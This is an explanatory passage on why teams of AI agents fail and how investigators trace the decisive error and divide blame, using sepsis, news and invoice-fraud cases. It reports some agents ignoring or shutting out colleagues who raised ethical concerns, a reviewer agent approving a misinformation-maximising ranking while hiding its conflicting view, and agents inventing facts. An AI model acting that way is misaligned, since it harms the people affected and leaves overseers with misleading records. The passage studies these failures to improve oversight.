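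The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours could account for. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team. This advantage fell to 18.4 points when they adjusted for testing, to 16.8 when they added noticing the harm, and to 3.9 when they added trying to fix it. Together, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

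That percentage does not measure cause, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours. A run might include a fix but score well for some other reason. The model that labelled the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

The coders may have behaved reasonably. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers train agents to follow their instructions closely, and that an agent that goes beyond its assignment can also cause harm. But if every agent stays within its part, nobody checks the whole. The hub in this experiment had an agent that knew the whole task and assigned all the work, yet no agent took responsibility for the result.

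An investigator who looks only for a bad action may miss this kind of failure. It helps to list the checks that somebody should have made, including at least one on the finished result, and identify which agent was supposed to make each one. If no agent was assigned a check, the mistake may be in how the work was divided.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported similar behaviour in teams of AI consultants and programmers. When a manager divided up a task, requirements that it left out of the assignments tended to be lost. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not. Some agents ignored the emails raising these concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. Anyone investigating such a group should check which agents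 dropped out of the conversation, because the final messages may come only from agents that agreed.

### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried a range of changes to the sepsis team.

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| One coder becomes safety lead for the whole system and may edit any file; the manager also writes a safety document for everyone | Reliably brought teams back to the single-agent level |
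| Safety lead alone | Worked with three models, uneven with the other two |
| Safety document alone | Small and inconsistent improvement |
| Group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement with two models |
| Review of each coder's work by a separate reviewer, another coder or the manager | Unreliable, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system |
| Every coder told that it is personally responsible for safety | Unreliable |
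| Coders required to take safety concerns to the manager | Unreliable |

The failure of escalation is especially relevant to hubs. Both the manager and the safety lead were single agents responsible for the whole system. But the manager could not edit the files and depended on coders to report problems, and in most ordinary team runs nobody had noticed one. The safety lead's job was to make sure the finished system was safe, and it could fix a fault in any part. The experiment did not test these differences separately, but they plausibly explain the results.

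Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document worked differently, by making coders more cautious within their own parts, which would explain why it combined well with a safety lead. The document did not lead agents to test the program or notice harm more often, and the mediation analysis attributed only 6% of its benefit to the three behaviours.

Review by other agents has a poor record of catching errors. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, an agent devised a way of ranking news articles that maximised misinformation, then asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method itself, but it approved the ranking without mentioning the conflict. More generally, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. An entry marked "reviewed" is therefore poor evidence that anyone considered the whole result.

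The evidence was weaker on a second task, in which Srinivasan and colleagues' agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. The agents had to attract as many views as possible while avoiding misinformation, which was usually more popular. Teams again did worse than single agents, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the first task and the smallest on this one, so a model's good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

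Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of the gap on the news task, and that share was not statistically significant. Agents noticed harm in about 7% of ordinary team runs, so they rarely tried to fix it. The safety lead and document together were still the most reliable remedy, but they left teams running on Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind a single agent. Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results well, but it explains the news results only partly at most.

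All the models in *Aligning AI Teams* came from Anthropic. Shen and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models and did not find the same general gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone. An investigator shouldn't assume every team has this weakness.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

The sepsis and news experiments compared hubs with single agents, so they don't show whether peers would have done better. A third experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Agents wrote consulting proposals, either in a flat team of eleven or in a hierarchy of twelve, where a partner delegated work through four managers. A model then scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7.

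With Opus 4.7 and instructions that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points below a single agent and the hierarchy 0.95 below. But many of the single-agent runs had no usable score. When the researchers kept only the four scenarios with complete data, the flat team did worse, at 0.68 below the single agent compared with 0.51 for the hierarchy. When they used a smaller model to score all the runs, the hierarchy did worse again, at 1.22 below compared with 0.74 for the flat team. Both teams scored below the single agent in all three comparisons, but it is unclear which team was safer.

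Shen and colleagues compared 90 teams of 3 to 16 agents, with structures that included hierarchies, hubs and flat groups. The gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on the structure. Hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both ethics and business value.

If ownership of the whole doesn't come from having a hub, a designer can add it to either kind of system. In version A of the invoice case, the company could make one agent, either the orchestrator or a worker, responsible for judging whether the invoice as a whole is genuine. It could let that agent search the order database and the supplier's records, and hold the payment. In version B, the company could give the same job to one of the three peers and leave the others to vote as before. Either way, that agent would have a reason to consider the missing order and the changed bank details together.

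## Finding the decisive error

A full record of a failed run usually contains several mistakes. Some did no harm, and some only repeated an earlier one. To repair the system, or to decide who should answer for the result, an investigator needs to know which mistake caused the failure. Researchers call this the decisive error but define it differently, and in the invoice case the choice of definition changes which agent is responsible.

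### The first correctable mistake or the last missed chance

Zhang and colleagues treat a run as a series of steps, with exactly one agent acting at each. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. We replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, and let the later ones adjust. If τ(i, t) is the resulting run, then:

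Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

The mistake is decisive if Δ(i, t) = 1, which means that correcting it turns failure into success. A run can have several decisive errors, and Zhang and colleagues then choose the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the pair with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* looks instead for the point at which failure became inevitable:

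t* = the smallest t for which every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t ends in failure

The agent that acted at t* is responsible. Suppose a research agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it. The research agent is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. The second definition makes the verifier responsible, because the system could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error.

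The second definition is hard to apply literally. Language models are unpredictable, and a later agent might always happen to notice the problem, so very little is inevitable before the final answer goes out. The annotators of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* therefore had to consider roles, counting a later chance to correct the error if an agent was explicitly responsible for checking. This makes the definition usable, but it means that what seems to be a question about cause also depends on a judgement about fault.

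*LongRCA Bench* (2026) uses a third rule, which defines the root of a failure as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end of the run. In its 1,140 failed runs, the root came a median of 48 steps before the end. An investigator who starts from the visible failure may therefore have to search back through many steps.

### The invoice case under each definition

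Suppose that in version A the records agent reports first, then the vendor agent, then the budget agent. We correct the records agent's report to "not clear: no matching order". If every later step stays the same, the orchestrator still pays. It also pays if we let it decide again, because it still has the two clear reports that the company's rule requires. Correcting only the vendor agent's report doesn't change the outcome either. On this strict reading, neither false report is decisive, although correcting both would have left only one clear report, which is too few under the rule.

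Zhang and colleagues, however, let the later steps be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". A competent orchestrator that learned there was no matching order would refuse to pay, since it is allowed to depart from the two-report rule. The records agent's error then becomes decisive. The vendor agent's error does too, because a warning about changed bank details should also have stopped the payment, but the records agent's error came first.

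This reading assumes that the orchestrator would have done what it *should* have done. It might have followed the rule and paid anyway, and then correcting the records agent's report would not have saved the money. Only a rerun could show which is more likely.

The orchestrator could also have refused on its own. Refusing would have prevented the loss on any reading, but the definition covers only mistakes, and whether paying was a mistake depends on what the reports showed. All three were clear, with no mention of a missing order or a new account. If a competent orchestrator would have asked what "acceptable" meant, paying without asking was a mistake. Otherwise, the payment was a cause of the loss but not an error.

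In version B, no single vote is decisive, because changing one vote and keeping the others the same still leaves two votes to clear. If the agents can respond to a corrected report before they vote, the records agent's error is again the earliest decisive one.

| Definition | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error, with later steps unchanged | The payment, if it was a mistake | None |
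| Earliest decisive error, with later steps responding correctly | The records agent's report | The records agent's report |
| Point of no return, if the orchestrator had to check the reports | The payment | Does not apply |
| Point of no return, if nobody had to check the reports | The vendor agent's report | The vendor agent's report |

The last row may look odd, but an honest warning about the bank details could still have stopped the payment after the records agent's false report. Once the vendor agent had made its false report, only the budget check was left, which could not expose the fraud.

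Identifying the "earliest" error also requires the steps to have an order. The votes in version B were simultaneous, so they don't fit a definition in which one agent acts at a time. The same problem arises in version A if the orchestrator sends out all three checks at once. The two false reports are then concurrent, and their order may depend only on which agent finished sooner, which seems a poor reason to hold one agent responsible and excuse the other.

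### Asking a model to read the log

Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, the first dataset for testing whether a language model can find the decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams that a program called CaptainAgent assembled for particular tasks and 58 from Magentic-One.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run. To judge a web-browsing agent, for instance, they had to visit the websites themselves and check whether the information had been available.

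The annotators' labels only partly follow the definition. Under the guidelines, they had to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, even if no agent had made an obvious one, and then find the step where it occurred. They did not test the labels by correcting that step and running the system again, so each label is an expert's opinion about what would have happened if they had.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three methods:

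- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and gives an agent and a step. This is the cheapest method, because it needs only one reading.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. It has to reread the earlier steps each time, so the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of steps it reads.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left. A log of 130 steps takes at most eight rounds.

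The best results were 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step. They came from different methods, although the paper's abstract attributes both to "the best method". Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, perhaps because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour, while going step by step worked best for finding the step. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step, so the best step result was barely better than chance.

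The methods did worse on long logs. Zhang and colleagues sorted the Magentic-One runs into five groups by length, and in the longest group, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step. However, a single reading of the whole log came within five steps of the labelled error in 43% of the Magentic-One runs, which would still save a human investigator a good deal of reading.

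The methods were also better at finding patterns across many runs. All three correctly identified the web-browsing worker as the agent most often responsible in Magentic-One. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve first, but it would not help the invoice company explain a particular payment.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were probably too low even at the time. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the Magentic-One runs with two small changes to the prompt. They numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the experts' guidelines. GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the decisive step rose from 6% to 24%, so some of its earlier errors may have come from miscounting the steps.

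### Following how a mistake spread

A model that reads a log from start to finish can easily pick the most noticeable mistake, such as a badly formatted answer, instead of the one that caused the failure. Several newer methods first build a graph of the steps, with an arrow from each step to the later steps it influenced.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first lists every suspicious step. It draws an arrow from one step to another only if the first came earlier, the second would not have happened without the first, and the first was enough to make the second plausible. A language model judges the last two conditions. It then proposes a decisive error and searches the graph in both directions from that error for a better candidate.

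To compare the candidates, a model writes a corrected version of the run and imagines how it would have ended if only the first few steps had been corrected. The score for a step is the improvement that comes from correcting it as well:

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

S(i) measures how close the imagined answer is to the right one when steps 1 to i are correct. No agent runs again, so the score depends on how well the model predicts what the agents would have done.

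In one Magentic-One run, the task was to find the missing character in a piece of code written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, and the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9. At step 12, an assistant made up a solution from them. The method identified step 12 as the decisive error. According to Wang and colleagues, correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped but would not have been enough. When no single correction would make a run succeed, they instead define the decisive error as the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

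Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, argue that knowing where information came from isn't enough. In one of their examples, a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and a later agent repeats the mistake. The graph would connect all of these steps without showing where the error began.

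Their method therefore checks, at selected handoffs, whether the receiving agent used what it was given faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an old one, or repaired one. In the invoice case, the vendor agent introduced an error when it turned "the details have changed" into "acceptable", and the orchestrator passed it on. The method could find the vendor agent's error only if the log included that agent's lookup. A model then reads the whole run again with these findings attached, and may still choose a step with no findings as the decisive error.

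The results on Who&When are much better than in 2025. None of the methods in this table had the correct answer to the task.

| Method | CaptainAgent runs, step accuracy | Magentic-One runs, step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, GPT-4o (2025) | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| All at once, Jev (2026) | 50.0% | 24.1% |
| BLADE, Jev (2026) | 54.0% | 31.0% |

Most of the improvement came before Guo and colleagues added their audit of handoffs. Jev, a newer model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options, did far better than GPT-4o with a single reading. The audit added four or five correct runs in each group. Across a larger set of 1,228 runs, it raised average step accuracy by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.6). Analysing the whole set cost about $1.90.

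Wang and colleagues' best results were similar, at 53.2% and 24.1%, but their method used the correct answer, which an investigator often doesn't have. In the invoice case, the company knows that it should not have paid, but someone asking why a research report is wrong may not know what the right report would have said.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Researchers can avoid relying on experts' opinions by causing the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. To build it, researchers took successful runs, planted one error in each, and kept the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure.

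Guo and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.9% of Magentic-One runs with planted errors and 31.0% of natural failures in the same system. The planted runs are probably easier because everything else in them was good enough to succeed. A natural failure may contain several weak steps, any of which could be the decisive one. Accuracy on the planted runs also fell to 56.1% when the agents took more than seven steps.

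The handoff findings were also more informative for planted errors. When the audit found that a decision introduced an error, that decision was the decisive step 59.5% of the time in the planted runs, but only 11.9% in the original Who&When. An investigator of a real failure should therefore treat such a finding as a reason to examine the step, not as proof that the step was decisive.

Planted errors can leave unintended clues. In 636 of the 811 planted runs from Magentic-One, the altered step was the only one that differed from its copy in the orchestrator's progress ledger. A method could have found the error by comparing each step with its copy, without understanding the task, so Guo and colleagues removed the copies before testing.

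### How much a fuller record helps

The original Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably from those logs. The paper's own dataset of 220 failed runs includes each agent's full input, along with its tool results, settings and place in the system. A model could browse a run and open any step in detail. The researchers then removed parts of the record to see how much each mattered.

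| Record available to the model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the agents' settings and the system's design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Moving from outputs alone to the full trace improved step accuracy by 76% in relative terms, and agent accuracy by 22%. The inputs mattered most for finding the step. If the vendor agent wrote "acceptable", an investigator needs its input to know whether it ignored a changed account or never received the information. The model was GPT-4o and had the correct answers, so the absolute scores are weak evidence about newer models. The comparison between records is more useful because everything else stayed the same.

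Early mistakes were hard to find even with full traces. In Magentic-One, the method identified 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third, where most decisive steps occurred. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step fails, and that failure is easier to notice.

Later tests did not always reproduce the 2025 finding that going through a log step by step locates the decisive error more often than reading it all at once. With these longer traces, reading everything at once found the step more often (28% versus 17%). In Guo and colleagues' tests on Who&When, reading everything at once did better on the CaptainAgent runs (50.0% versus 39.7%), but going step by step did slightly better on the Magentic-One runs (27.6% versus 24.1%). No single method seems to be best for every model and every kind of log.

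### Correct one step and run it again

All the methods so far predict what would have happened. Rerunning the system from the suspected step, with one change, tests it.

Ma and colleagues automated this for Magentic-One. They first divide a log into attempts, because an orchestrator often abandons one plan for another, and each attempt can have its own decisive error. For each attempt, they use a model to propose which step was faulty and write a correction, either a new plan or a clearer instruction to a worker. They then rerun the system from that step with the correction in place. With these corrections, 18% of the failed attempts on one set of tasks and 28% on another succeeded, and the reruns confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the proposed explanations. In a second framework, tested on mathematics problems, 49% of the failed attempts succeeded after correction.

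A successful rerun shows that the change was enough to repair the run, but not that the original step was wrong. Ma and colleagues change only the orchestrator's plans and messages, so a rerun may succeed because a very detailed instruction makes up for a weak worker. They also found that several different changes could each make the same task succeed. A failed rerun doesn't rule out an orchestrator error either, because a worker that lacks a necessary tool may fail whatever its instructions are.

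A language model may also succeed on a second try by chance, so the investigator needs unchanged reruns for comparison. Suppose the orchestrator in version A refuses to pay in 45 of 50 reruns with a corrected vendor report, and in 2 of 50 with the original. The correction clearly made a difference. If the orchestrator refuses in 20 of 50 either way, the correction had little effect, and the payment depended more on chance.

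*Seeing the Whole Elephant* also tested reruns. A model proposed up to three candidate errors, changed the input at each one, and watched the next three steps to see whether the agents behaved better. Step accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%, and agent accuracy hardly changed. The researchers kept the window short because chance differences build up as a run goes on, but three steps are too few to show whether the run would have succeeded.

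Reruns can also produce training data. AgenTracer is a small model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Guo and colleagues explain that the labels came from replaying runs with changes. Once trained, the model can predict the decisive step from a log without further reruns. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* tried to reproduce the method, which had no runnable code available, but could not match the published results.

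Peer agents are harder to rerun than an orchestrator. In version A, an investigator can give the orchestrator a changed set of reports and repeat one decision. In version B, a corrected report could affect three votes, so all three agents have to restart from a consistent point. If one agent's memory already contained a message that another had not yet sent, the rerun would start from a situation that could never have occurred. Ma and colleagues left out systems whose agents act at the same time.

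### Is it easier with an orchestrator?

Who&When is not a fair test of whether errors are harder to find in an orchestrated system, because its runs differ too much in length. The orchestrated runs, from Magentic-One, have up to 130 steps, while the CaptainAgent runs have at most 10, so a Magentic-One run can have far more places for an error to be. Guo and colleagues' method found the step with the decisive error in 31.0% of the Magentic-One runs and 54.0% of the CaptainAgent runs. Random guessing would find it 4% of the time in the Magentic-One runs and 19% of the time in the CaptainAgent runs.

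Even the step counts for CaptainAgent and Magentic-One aren't comparable, because Who&When leaves out the process by which a CaptainAgent team decides who acts next but divides the same process in Magentic-One into several steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* counts calls to the language model instead, and reports averages of 9.6 for CaptainAgent and 28.8 for Magentic-One. Neither system is peer-to-peer, since CaptainAgent also has a controller that coordinates the team it assembles.

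*Seeing the Whole Elephant* ran the same two systems on tasks from the same two collections and recorded full traces from both. The gap disappeared, with the main method finding the step in 30.6% of the CaptainAgent failures and 30.8% of the Magentic-One failures, and the agent in 67% of each system's failures. This suggests that length and missing information explain much of the difference in Who&When, although the new runs differed from the old ones in other ways.

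The planted errors in Who&When Pro allow a comparison with a debate among agents, which is closer to version B.

| System | How the agents work together | Step accuracy on planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Orchestrator and workers | 80.9% |
| MetaGPT | Pipeline | 65.4% |
| DyLAN | Debate | 56.6% |

The orchestrated system ranks first here. The three systems also differ in their agents, software and logs, so the orchestrator may not explain the result. Scoring was different too for DyLAN, where a prediction was correct if it identified the right agent in the right round.

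*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It planted errors in two multi-agent designs, MacNet and DyLAN, gave both the same two sets of mathematics problems, and collected 1,200 failed runs for each combination of design and problem set. But it didn't compare an orchestrated system with a peer-to-peer one. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* notes that how agents collaborate affects which failures people can observe and attribute, and that earlier surveys had largely neglected this connection.

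None of these experiments changes the structure alone. A better one would give the same agents the same tasks, once with an orchestrator and once with a vote, plant the same false report in both, keep equally full records, and measure how often investigators found the planted error. Working as peers may itself lengthen runs, so matching run lengths would remove part of the structure's effect. It might be fairest to report accuracy both for all runs and for runs of similar length.

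### When experts give different answers

All of these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the system had made several attempts with different errors. In five, the orchestrator and a worker had both done something wrong. In one run, for example, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

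*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that several answers can be valid at once. Its dataset, MP-Bench, draws on 289 runs of Magentic-One and CaptainAgent teams. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure, gave their reasons, and described what the agent should have done.

| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
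|---|---|
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| Only one | 56.1% |

The experts often disagreed because they had different ideas of how to do the task. An expert who thinks the agent should search the web first will see writing code without searching as a mistake. Another may consider the code a sensible start and find the first mistake later.

MP-Bench ranks the marked steps by how many experts chose them and scores a model by how closely its ranking matches, with 1 being a perfect score. On the Magentic-One runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Combining the answers of models from different companies raised the score to about 0.50, which suggests that a second answer helps more when it comes from a different kind of model than when it comes from the same one.

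From these results, In and colleagues conclude that models looked bad at this task mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer. This is partly right. In Ma and colleagues' review, GPT-5 found the labelled step in 7% of the cases where the reviewers were unsure of the label and 53% of those where they trusted it. It still missed nearly half of the cases with trusted labels, so the tests were not the only problem.

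Another, simpler explanation for the disagreement in MP-Bench is that the experts had no common rule for choosing between mistakes and could mark as many steps as they liked. The experts for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, who had a definition and had to choose one step, agreed more often than chance would predict, though far from always. A shared definition can remove some disagreement, and reruns can remove more by showing whether a correction rescues the run. Even so, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer, although its creators planted the errors.

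The remaining disagreement is about standards. Three experts with the complete record of version A could agree on every event and the result of every rerun, and still disagree about which error was decisive. One might choose the records agent's report because it came first, another the vendor agent's report because that agent had seen the warning sign, and a third the orchestrator's decision to pay without asking. A developer can fix all three without choosing between them, but an insurer deciding who should bear the $48,000 needs some way to weigh them.

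## Dividing responsibility when no single step was decisive

Suppose a different company owned each of the three agents in version B of the invoice case. Like Thompson's officials, each company could argue in its defense that the $48,000 would have been paid anyway, and all three would be right.

The owners are relying on the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when an outcome has more support than it needs. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this in *Responsibility and Blame* with two elections. Each of the winner's six votes is necessary in a 6–5 win, but no single vote is necessary in an 11–0 win, so none of the votes counts as a cause under the test.

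### A model of the payment

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with this by writing the case down as a structural model. This is a set of variables, with an equation for each one that depends on the others. In version B, let R, V and B be 1 if the records, vendor and budget agents vote to clear, and 0 if they don't:

Paid = 1 if R + V + B ≥ 2; otherwise 0

In version A, R, V and B stand for the workers' reports, and O is 1 if the orchestrator approves the payment:

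Paid = 1 if O = 1 and R + V + B ≥ 2; otherwise 0

The second equation assumes that the orchestrator can refuse to pay and always does so when it has fewer than two clear reports. An investigator finds out what would have happened by setting a variable to a different value and recalculating.

Roughly, Halpern and Pearl count an act as a cause if the outcome depends on it, either in the actual circumstances or after other changes that would not alter the outcome by themselves. As in Thompson's version of the test, removing any one vote in version B doesn't stop the payment but makes the other two votes necessary, so each of the three counts as a cause.

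Legal scholars have a similar test, called NESS, for whether an act was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with the structural definition. The owners' excuse fails under either test.

### Degree of responsibility

Being a cause is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern add a score:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

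An act that was a cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that act. An act that was not a cause scores 0. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning vote scores 1. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch first, so each vote scores 1/6. Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the score matches, at least qualitatively, how people divide responsibility.

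In version B, one other vote has to change before any given vote is critical, so each agent scores 1/2. In version A, the orchestrator scores 1 because it could have stopped the payment by itself. Each worker scores 1/2 because one other report would have to change before its own became critical.

The score depends on what the causal model includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. A model that records only who threw gives each of them 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0. Suzy then scores 1, or 1/2 if we exclude the unlikely case in which Billy throws and misses.

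The votes in version B were simultaneous, so no agent was in Billy's position. But if the agents had voted one at a time and the payment tool had paid after the second vote, a model that recorded the order would give the third voter no responsibility.

### Shares that add up

The degrees of responsibility add up to 2.5 in version A and 1.5 in version B, so they can't be used directly as shares of a loss. Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, always add up to the full amount being divided. The calculation starts with no agent having cleared the invoice and adds the agents' actual choices one at a time, in every possible order. In each ordering, the agent whose choice completes the conditions for payment gets the credit. An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of orderings in which it gets the credit.

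Three agents can vote in six orders. The second to vote always completes the payment, and each agent is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

In version A, the four agents can be ordered in 24 ways. The orchestrator completes the payment if at least two workers come before it, which happens in the 12 orders where it is third or fourth. A given worker completes the payment only if it comes third, after the orchestrator and one other worker, which happens in four orders.

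| Version | Agent | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Share of $48,000 by Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Orchestrator | 1 | 1/2 | $24,000 |
| A | Each worker | 1/2 | 1/6 | $8,000 |
| B | Each voter | 1/2 | 1/3 | $16,000 |

Unlike the degree of responsibility, the Shapley value can also reflect a player's membership in more than one responsible group. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) describes a case in which players 1 and 3 form one responsible pair and players 2 and 3 form another. All three players have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The Shapley value, calculated by counting orderings, gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, because player 3 belongs to both pairs.

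Both scores depend on the assumptions in the equations. Suppose the orchestrator in version A would have refused to pay after even one bad report. The payment would then have needed all three clear reports and the orchestrator's approval, so each of the four agents would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/4. The orchestrator's share of the loss would fall from $24,000 to $12,000 because of how it would have responded to a bad report, even though it never received one.

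### The agent that made no mistake

The budget agent was right that the funds existed, yet it has the same scores as the records and vendor agents, and its owner would have to pay $16,000 in version B. The arithmetic is correct, but the equations include only which agents cleared the invoice, not whether they should have. These numbers therefore measure causal weight, and an investigator also needs a standard of conduct for each role to measure fault.

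*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) illustrates the difference with a crash at a junction. One driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other obeys the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A rule based only on consequences puts more blame on the second driver. The budget agent is in much the same position as that driver, since it could have helped stop the payment only by falsely reporting that there was no money.

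One way to bring in a standard is to replace each agent's conduct in the calculation with what its role required. Conduct that already met the standard stays the same. In version B, the records and vendor agents would both have voted "not clear", and stopping the payment takes both corrections. They each get 1/2 of the responsibility, and the budget agent gets none.

In version A, the shares depend on what the orchestrator's job required. If it was entitled to rely on the reports, the records agent and the vendor agent again get 1/2 each. If it should have asked what "acceptable" meant and then refused, either doing so or correcting both false reports would have been enough to prevent the loss. The orchestrator then gets 2/3 and the other two agents get 1/6 each. Someone has to decide what the job required before any formula can produce these shares, and that decision determines whether the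 orchestrator is responsible for $32,000 of the loss.

Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure, the degree of blame, for what an agent knew. It averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible beforehand, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × degree of responsibility in s

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. None of them knows which rifle it is. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

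Suppose a vendor agent that sees changed bank details should put the chance of fraud at 1 in 5, while a budget agent that sees only an account balance should put it at 1 in 1,000. If each expects the other two agents to vote to clear, their degrees of blame for paying a fraudulent invoice are 0.1 and 0.0005. This separates the two agents well, but only because it uses the probabilities they should assign rather than the ones they actually assign. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is zero if judged by what the doctor believed, but high if judged by what the doctor should have read and tested.

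They also say openly that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives that were available, both of which matter to moral responsibility.

### Which rules conflict

Triantafyllou and colleagues' 2021 paper studies teams that make a series of decisions. It defines the total blame to be divided as the gap between the team's actual performance and the best it could have achieved. For each group of agents, it calculates how much of that gap the group could have closed by acting as well as possible while everyone else acted as before. The paper compares five rules for turning these figures into individual blame. The rules give the following results for version B, with the loss counted as 1.

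| Rule | Blame for each agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution: what the agent could have improved alone | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality: as much blame as possible, but no group gets more than it could have improved | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation: divides each group's possible improvement among its members, then averages over all groups | 4/21 | 4/7 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
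| Banzhaf index: like the Shapley value, but gives every group equal weight | 1/2 | 3/2 |

Marginal contribution is equivalent to the but-for test and fails in the same way. Under the Banzhaf index, the agents' shares of blame add up to more than the total loss. None of the five measures distinguishes the budget agent from the two agents that made mistakes, because they all measure what an agent could have achieved without accounting for its job.

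The Shapley value looks like the natural choice here, but it has a defect of its own. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can have all four of these properties:

- **Efficiency.** The blame adds up to exactly the loss.
- **Symmetry.** Agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- **Invariance.** An agent that makes no difference to any group gets no blame.
- **Performance monotonicity.** An agent never gets more blame for acting better while the others act as before.

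A game from their proof shows why. Two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if one agent chooses 2 and the other chooses 0 or 2. Any other combination of choices earns 0.9.

Suppose both agents choose 0. The team misses out on 2, and because the agents' positions are identical, each gets 1 unit of blame. Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead. The team earns 0.9, so it misses out on only 1.1. But the second agent's choice now makes no difference, so the first agent gets all 1.1 units of blame, more than before, even though it improved the result.

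The Shapley value has the first three properties, so it must lack the fourth. The paper's experiments show this. One agent moved across a grid in which some squares carried penalties, and a second agent could override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using an estimate of how reliable the first one was. When that estimate was correct, the second agent was acting as well as it could. Marginal contribution and average participation gave it the least blame in that case, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

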